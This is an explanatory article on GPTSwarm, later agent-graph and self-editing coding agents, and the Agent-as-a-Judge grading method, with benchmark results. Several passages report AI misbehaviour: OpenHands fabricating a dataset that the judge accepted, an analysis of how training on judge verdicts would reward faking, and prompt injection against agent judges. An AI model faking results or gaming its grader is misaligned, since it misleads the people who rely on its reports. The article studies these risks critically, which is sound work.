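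GPTSwarm used no optimization for its result on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that often require web searches or reading files. Seven tree-of-thought agents with search and file tools voted on each answer and got 18.45% right, against 9.70% for GPT-4-Turbo without tools. On the easiest level, a single model call scored 16.6%, one agent with tools 25.7% and seven agents 30.6%, so most of the gain came from the tools. People scored 94% on that level. Later systems have scored much higher on GAIA, and by February 2025 OpenAI had already announced about 67% for its Deep Research agent.

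### What other researchers made of it

GPTSwarm was selected for an oral presentation at ICML, and other groups soon built on its code or used it as a baseline. Many of them objected that it learns one set of connections for a whole task, so an easy question goes through the same network of agents as a hard one.

Vierling, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Input Conditioned Graph Generation for Language Agents*, extended the GPTSwarm code so that a language model reads each question and sets the edge probabilities for it. They trained this model with REINFORCE too. On crosswords, it made almost no difference (20.4% against 20.0% for the original method, both with the small model Llama 3 8B). It helped more on a mixture of English and Chinese general-knowledge questions, which differ more from one another, raising accuracy from 44.7% to 50.3%. They also reran GPTSwarm's test with lying agents, and GPTSwarm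 did worse than in the original test. Its learned graphs were only 1.5 times as likely to include an edge from a truthful agent as one from a liar, compared with 2.7 times for the new method.

Leong and Wu (2025), in *DynaSwarm*, write that REINFORCE is unstable, for the reason the example with three lucky samples illustrates. They replace it with a method that also learns to predict the average score and subtracts the prediction. Their system then keeps the four best graphs and trains a model to choose among them for each question. In a pilot experiment on crosswords, the four graphs scored between 0.192 and 0.208, but their ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. Some of that change could be noise, since the differences are so small.

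Cost was the other common complaint. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that a group of agents could lose 10 to 30% of its connections at random and sometimes improve. Their method, AgentPrune, learns a weight for each connection over a few rounds and then permanently deletes those with low weights. Applied to GPTSwarm with five GPT-4 agents, it cut the cost of running GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from $234.76 to $57.17, and accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.6%. On MMLU, cost fell by half and accuracy fell by about one point.

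In the same experiments, learned connections gave GPTSwarm little advantage on MMLU, where it scored 83.98%, a random graph 83.76% and a single agent with a good reasoning prompt 83.78%. GPTSwarm had a larger lead on GSM8K, scoring 89.7% against 86.1% for the random graph. It also led on HumanEval, but the margin is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues give its score as 88.49% in one place and 84.49% in another.

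*G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a companion method, uses a neural network to design a graph for each question from descriptions of the question and the agents. Asked for a function that measures the length of a string, it used only two of five available agents. The paper reports 95.1% on GSM8K, more than five points above GPTSwarm, with about 40% fewer tokens overall. Nearly all of that reduction came in training, where G-Designer used 0.27 million tokens and GPTSwarm 5.5 million. Answering the questions took 8.2 and 8.4 million tokens, respectively. The two companion papers share a lead author and GPTSwarm scores, so they don't confirm each other independently.

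G-Designer's experiments do support one of GPTSwarm's original claims. When the researchers tampered with the prompt of one agent in five, GPTSwarm's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, while that of some simple structures fell by up to 11.

*Multi-Agent Design* (2025) goes further in questioning the emphasis on connections. In its comparison, graph optimization mainly made a fully connected swarm cheaper to run, and better prompts contributed more to accuracy. This fits the crossword results, where adding examples to the prompts helped more than replacing random connections with learned ones. The paper's proposed method, which optimizes both prompts and connections, beat GPTSwarm by 8% on the MATH benchmark and 6% on HumanEval.

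Other projects also automate agent design but search differently. AFlow, which Zhuge co-wrote, also treats a workflow as a graph of model calls. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries variations and spends more effort on the promising branches, according to *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026). In ADAS, by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, a "meta agent" searches for new agent designs. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) says ADAS outperformed human designs on several comprehension and reasoning tasks. But *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* also cites AGORA, a study in which plain chain of thought, a simpler method, often held up well with much less computation.

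Graphs have become common in software for building agents, though few of them are learned. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) singles out GPTSwarm for optimizing connections, but notes that most production frameworks still rely on developer-defined templates.

### Sending feedback back through the graph

The KAUST group's follow-up, *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (Wang, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), concentrated on prompts and left the edges fixed. GPTSwarm's node optimizer uses each node's inputs and outputs, but it has no systematic way to trace a wrong final answer to the node that caused it. The newer method starts from written feedback on the final answer and works backwards. At each node, a language model is given the inputs, the output and the criticism of that output, and writes feedback for the nodes that supplied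 the inputs.

The model needs all the inputs together. If one node supplies a price, another a quantity, and a third multiplies them, the comment "the total is too high" isn't enough to tell which number is wrong. Knowing that the quantity was correct would point to the price. An earlier method, TextGrad, ignores these neighbouring inputs, which Wang and colleagues consider a serious flaw.

Another model call then rewrites each prompt, using a batch of questions that were answered poorly. The program adopts the new prompts only if they do better on separate validation questions, a safeguard the group found essential. The group reports better results than TextGrad and two other methods on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The method depends on good feedback about the final answer, which a grader like the one in Agent-as-a-Judge might supply.

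### Agents that rewrite their own code

By 2025 the group had moved on to agents that edit their own code. The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Such proofs are usually impractical to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), from another group, replaces proof with testing. A coding agent modifies its own code, the system tests the new version on programming problems, and an archive keeps every version as a possible starting point for later ones.

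Choosing the parent by its test score has a weakness, according to Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper that Zhuge and Schmidhuber co-wrote. An agent may be good at programming and still produce poor successors. They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

value of an agent = tests passed by its clade / tests taken by its clade

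Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 2 of 10 each, while agent B passes only 4 of 10 but its two children pass 7 of 10 each. A has the better test score, 60% to 40%, but B has the better clade (the agent and its descendants), with 18 of 30 tests passed against 10 of 30. The program picks parents partly at random, favouring those with high clade values, so that agents with few tests still get a chance. It also decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one, which avoids wasting tests on a new agent that keeps failing.

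The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps GPTSwarm's fixed language models and its search guided by benchmark scores, but drops the swarm, the edge probabilities and REINFORCE. Its search is also much less restricted. GPTSwarm could only connect nodes that people had written and adjust their prompts, while an agent that edits its own code can add new tools or change its whole procedure.

The comparison used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix problems in real software projects. All methods began with the same agent, which solved 24 tasks.

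| Method | Tasks solved | Processor time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, another self-editing agent | 30 | not comparable (repeated errors) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 | 517 |

A lead of two tasks is small, and the time saved is the clearer result. Clade scores also predicted the success of later descendants better than the other systems' measures, with a correlation of 0.78 on these tasks, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

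In the paper's title, "human-level" agent development means that the resulting agent matched the best agents designed by people, not that it matched human programmers. On SWE-bench Lite tasks not used in the search, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human design. All three used GPT-5 mini. The improvement from the search therefore carried over to new tasks, and the agent performed about as well as the human design.

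The title also calls the system an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of a clade's future would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, but only under assumptions such as proofs that use no resources and tests that can be repeated at will. The real system only estimates that future from past tests, and the theorem doesn't establish how closely this approximates a Gödel machine.

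The self-improvement is also limited. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that generates instructions for each modification, and the agent can't change it. *Hyperagents* makes that procedure editable as well. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which builds on the Darwin system's code, the agent also can't change the rules for choosing parents and tests.

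Liu and colleagues scored 78.3% on the same 60 tasks in 2026, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). They used a different language model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from a better search.

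## Agent-as-a-Judge: grading agents with an agent

GPTSwarm and the self-editing agents that followed it improve by trial and error, so they need a score for every attempt. Most benchmarks supply only a pass or fail at the end. An agent asked to build a speech recognizer might load the data correctly, train a working model and then save its results in the wrong folder. It would get the same failing grade as an agent that wrote nothing. A person can tell the two apart by reading the code and logs, but that takes hours.

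In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, which came out of Zhuge's internship at Meta AI, Zhuge and colleagues use one agent to grade another's work. The usual automatic method, LLM-as-a-Judge, prompts a language model to grade an output without using tools or searching for evidence. An agent judge first looks through the project's files and then rules on each requirement separately. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had published something very similar three weeks earlier, as the group notes in a footnote.

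### The DevAI tasks

To test the judge, the group built DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI-development jobs such as recognizing emotions in speech or forecasting a shop chain's sales. The jobs have 365 requirements in total, each of which is either met or not, and many specify the exact file in which something should appear. The jobs also include 125 softer preferences. Requirements can depend on one another. For example, an agent can't plot a model's results before it has loaded the data.

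Task 51, which the group adapted from a Devin demonstration, asks for images with hidden text. It has three requirements:

- R0: the agent follows a blog post to set up the image-generating script in a particular file.
- R1: the images have 1080p resolution and are in the results folder. This depends on R0.
- R2: the results folder contains control images that embed the word "FUTURE". This depends on R1.

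Suppose an agent can't get the script to work and produces some 1080p images another way. Judged on its own, R1 is met, since images of the right size are in the right folder. If the grader also checks prerequisites, R1 fails because R0 did, and R2 fails too.

The group gave all 55 tasks to three open-source coding systems, each running on GPT-4o with a half-hour limit per task. Human experts then graded the results.

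| System | Requirements met, each on its own (%) | Requirements met, with prerequisites (%) | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.13 | 6.55 | 0 |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.80 | 28.96 | 1 |
| OpenHands | 42.89 | 28.68 | 1 |

The systems differed little in the last column, but MetaGPT was far behind in the other two. The time limit may have hurt GPT-Pilot in particular, which stopped by itself on only three tasks.

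DevAI does little to measure quality, though. If an agent is required to save the model's accuracy in a file, any accuracy meets the requirement. The group designed it this way because the tasks are well known and a system could easily be tuned to score well on them.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

For each requirement, the judge works through up to five modules:

1. **Graph** maps the project, including its files, its modules and the dependencies between them.
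2. **Locate** gives a language model the requirement and the folder structure, and gets back at most five file paths.
3. **Read** opens those files. It handles 33 formats, including code, images and video.
4. **Retrieve** searches the trajectory, the step-by-step record of the coding agent's thoughts, actions and error messages, for the latest steps involving those files.
5. **Ask** gives a language model the requirement and the evidence. The model has to answer "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and give a short reason that refers to the evidence.

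None of these modules runs the program, so the judge relies on the files and, when it has the trajectory, on what happened when the coding agent ran the program.

The group added the modules one at a time and measured the "alignment rate", the share of the judge's verdicts on OpenHands that matched the experts' consensus.

| Modules | Agreement with the experts (%) |
|---|---|
| Ask | 65.03 |
| Ask, graph | 75.95 |
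| Ask, graph, read | 82.24 |
| Ask, graph, read, locate | 90.44 |
| Ask, graph, read, locate, retrieve | 90.16 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from showing the model the right files. Retrieve made a difference of only one verdict on OpenHands, but it raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.88% to 86.61%. OpenHands sometimes never ran the code it had written, which left little in the trajectory for Retrieve to find.

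The original design had three more modules. When the group added one that searched the code for relevant snippets, agreement fell to 86.06%. The projects were so small that the judge could usually read all the code without it. Adding a planning module, which decided what to do next, brought agreement to 88.52%. The group suspects that its plans were unstable and produced inconsistent evidence. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts brought agreement to 87.97%. With memory, one mistaken verdict can lead to another. For example, a judge that has already approved the data loading may be too ready to approve the model trained on that data.

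These last two results are only about six and eight verdicts below the five-module version, which is weak evidence against planning and memory in general. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the memory module as a cautionary example, although its January version still listed the system among those that benefit from memory. The KAUST group also chose its modules by their agreement on OpenHands and then reported the same agreement as a result, which probably makes the final design look a little better than it is.

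### Agreement with human experts

Three experts first graded the work separately, which took them 58 hours in total. Any two of them disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the verdicts. Some of this was error and some was interpretation, since they had minimal instructions. For example, one expert excused failures that resulted only from an earlier failure, while another applied the wording literally and judged the code by eye. The three then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which took another 28.5 hours combined.

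The table shows how often each grader agreed with the consensus, in percent. The experts are in order of their agreement.

| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judge, with trajectories | 92.07 | 86.61 | 90.16 |
| Agent judge, without trajectories | 88.52 | 83.88 | 90.44 |
| LLM judge, with trajectories | 68.86 | 71.85 | 70.76 |
| LLM judge, without trajectories | 84.15 | 65.30 | 60.38 |
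| Best expert | 92.63 | 90.98 | 89.89 |
| Middle expert | 92.07 | 87.43 | 89.07 |
| Weakest expert | 83.33 | 76.23 | 78.15 |
| Average of the three experts | 89.34 | 84.88 | 85.70 |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.08 | 93.98 | 94.26 |

The agent judge agrees with the experts more often than the LLM judge in every comparison. The LLM judge's one good score, 84.15% on MetaGPT, is only about six points higher than a grader would get by rejecting everything, because MetaGPT failed 78% of the requirements. On OpenHands, rejecting everything would have scored 57%, and the LLM judge without trajectories scored only 60%.

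In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhuge and colleagues rank the agent judge above a single human and below a panel. The judge beats the average expert on all three systems when it has trajectories, but only on OpenHands when it doesn't. The group collected the trajectories carefully with custom code, and describes such data as nearly inaccessible in practice.

One weak expert also lowers the average. The judge with trajectories tied with the middle expert on MetaGPT, did worse on GPT-Pilot and did better on OpenHands. The best expert beat it on two of the three. A fairer summary is that the judge did about as well as one competent expert when it had the trajectories.

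A high agreement rate can also hide errors that are all in the same direction. With prerequisites counted, the experts rated GPT-Pilot and OpenHands at about 29% each. The agent judge without trajectories gave GPT-Pilot 40% and OpenHands 27%, making GPT-Pilot look clearly better. With trajectories, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

The comparison with human experts has flaws that could favor either side. The three experts made the consensus themselves, and they accepted any verdict they had all agreed on from the start. This gives each expert an advantage over the judge, which had no part in the debate. But all three also co-wrote the paper, so they had a stake in the judge's success. Zhuge had also co-written the papers on MetaGPT and OpenHands.

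For the 2025 version, the group therefore paid ten graduate students with no direct connection to the work to regrade seven OpenHands tasks. Their majority vote matched the consensus on 40 of 42 requirements. This small sample supports the consensus, but the group doesn't report how closely the judge's verdicts matched the students'.

The judge might also have been biased because it ran on the same version of GPT-4o as the coding systems, and a model might grade its own work too leniently. The group tried three other models in the judge. Agreement on OpenHands ranged from 87.76% with a Llama model to 92.95% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a shared model.

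Half of the judge's 36 errors on OpenHands concerned datasets or data processing. In one case, OpenHands made up a dataset in place of a well-known collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The group says the judge checked the file's path and contents and accepted the dataset as genuine, although their table of failures swaps the judge's verdict and the correct one.

### What the judge costs

The agent judge took 118 minutes and cost $30.58 in language-model fees. The experts took 86.5 hours, which the group prices at $1,297.50 by assuming $15 an hour, a low wage for an AI expert. By these figures, the agent judge saved about 98% of both the time and the money.

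However, the human cost covers three experts and a long debate, while the judge performs more like a single expert. One expert's first round took about 19 hours, or $290 at the same wage, and the judge still costs about a tenth of that.

The LLM judge cost nearly the same, $29.63, because it had no modules to pick out the relevant material, so it had to process more text. It finished in 11 minutes. The agent judge gave better verdicts but took about ten times as long, which matters if an agent has to wait for them.

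### Using the verdicts as rewards

Zhuge and colleagues describe several possible uses for the judge beyond ranking coding agents, none of which they tested. An agent could consult the judge while working and fix a failed requirement before moving on. In training, the verdicts could serve as rewards for individual steps, which would make learning easier than a single reward at the end. They also imagine a "flywheel effect" in which the judge and the agents keep improving each other.

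One obstacle is that real requests rarely come with a list of requirements. People wrote DevAI's requirements to be explicit and easy to check, and two reviewers then went over them. An ordinary user sends only a paragraph, which someone would have to turn into requirements, and a mistake in that step would count against the agent. The agreement figures also leave out DevAI's preferences, such as making an image "visually appealing", which are closer to what users often care about. Some later judges write their own criteria. You et al. describe one called DREAM, which turns each research question into a set of factual checks before it grades the report.

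A more serious problem is that agents can learn to exploit a judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a requirement succeeds 30% of the time and the judge is right 90% of the time. The agent gets a "satisfied" in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of its honest attempts. If the judge always accepts a convincing fake dataset, faking gets a "satisfied" every time, so training on the judge's verdicts will favour faking. The 90% is a poor guide to this risk because the group measured it on systems that weren't rewarded for passing the judge.

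The group criticizes developers who tailor agents to SWE-bench, and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The same law applies to the group's own judge. In the 2025 version, they also warn that a flawed judge's errors may spread unchecked and that relying on it could reduce human oversight. You et al. add the danger of prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in the material the judge reads. An agent judge is especially exposed because it opens files and web pages that others have written.

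### Later tests of agent judges

The method soon spread into commercial software. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, published a discussion of the paper when agent judges were still a theoretical idea. By 2026 the company offered an agent judge as a product feature.

DevAI covers only one kind of work, and its judge only reads. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agent judges more broadly, with 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts by agents. The tasks involve searching the web, changing files and databases, and using office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program replays the agent's actions to restore the final state of the computer. The judge can then query the database directly or look at the finished slide.

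Shi and colleagues didn't reuse Zhuge's modules. They gave the language model tools and let it decide when to call them, so the benchmark tests the general idea and not the KAUST design. They measured F1, which combines precision P (the share of approved attempts that really succeeded) with recall R (the share of successful attempts that the judge approved):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
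|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.00 | 72.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.49 | 77.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.05 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points to both models. Only DeepSeek with tools beat the best LLM judges, though Shi and colleagues write that their agent judges did so consistently. GPT-5 mini with tools stayed below Gemini 3 Pro without them, so a stronger model can at least partly make up for a lack of evidence.

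The averages give each of seven task groups equal weight, although the three office groups contain only 104 of the 516 attempts. GPT-5 mini made its largest gains in the office groups, with 31 points on presentations compared with 2 on databases. If every attempt counted equally, its overall gain would be closer to 10 points, while DeepSeek's would stay at about 13 or 14.

F1 also favours lenient judges. If half of all attempts succeed, a judge that approves everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 68 on the file tasks and 67 on the database tasks, where successes and failures are roughly balanced. It is hard to tell how good those verdicts were without separate figures for precision and recall.

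More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini did best at its medium reasoning setting, and DeepSeek did slightly worse with extended reasoning than without it. Letting the judge take more steps in the environment helped, especially when the step limit had been low.

You et al. reported a less favourable result in the November 2026 version of their survey. They compared five agent judges with three ordinary models trained to reason about which of two answers is better, and found "no uniform agentic advantage". The strongest agent judge, TIR-Judge, which can run code, led on two of three benchmarks. On the third, JudgeBench, it scored 66.7%, while the best ordinary model scored 67.7%. Two other agent judges scored about 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

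These results are more consistent with AJ-Bench than they seem. The survey's benchmarks present two finished answers, usually with nothing else to inspect, so a judge gains little from being able to look for more evidence. In AJ-Bench, the decisive evidence is often in a file or database that an LLM judge can't open. Groups of agents likewise had most to gain when some members had information that others lacked. You et al. therefore call for benchmarks that test the search for evidence. They also note that an agent judge can go wrong at any step, for example by checking the wrong claim or misreading a tool's output, and still produce a verdict that looks well supported.

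Newer judges interact with what they test as well as inspecting an agent's finished work. Shi and colleagues cite RealDevWorld, a 2025 project co-written by Zhuge that tests finished software through its graphical interface. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge enters a simulated world as another character and sets up situations that reveal how the tested agent behaves. For instance, it can mention an earlier event to find out whether the agent remembers it. Before each test, the judge plans what would count as a pass, a fail or too little evidence. If there is too little evidence, it can try another situation.
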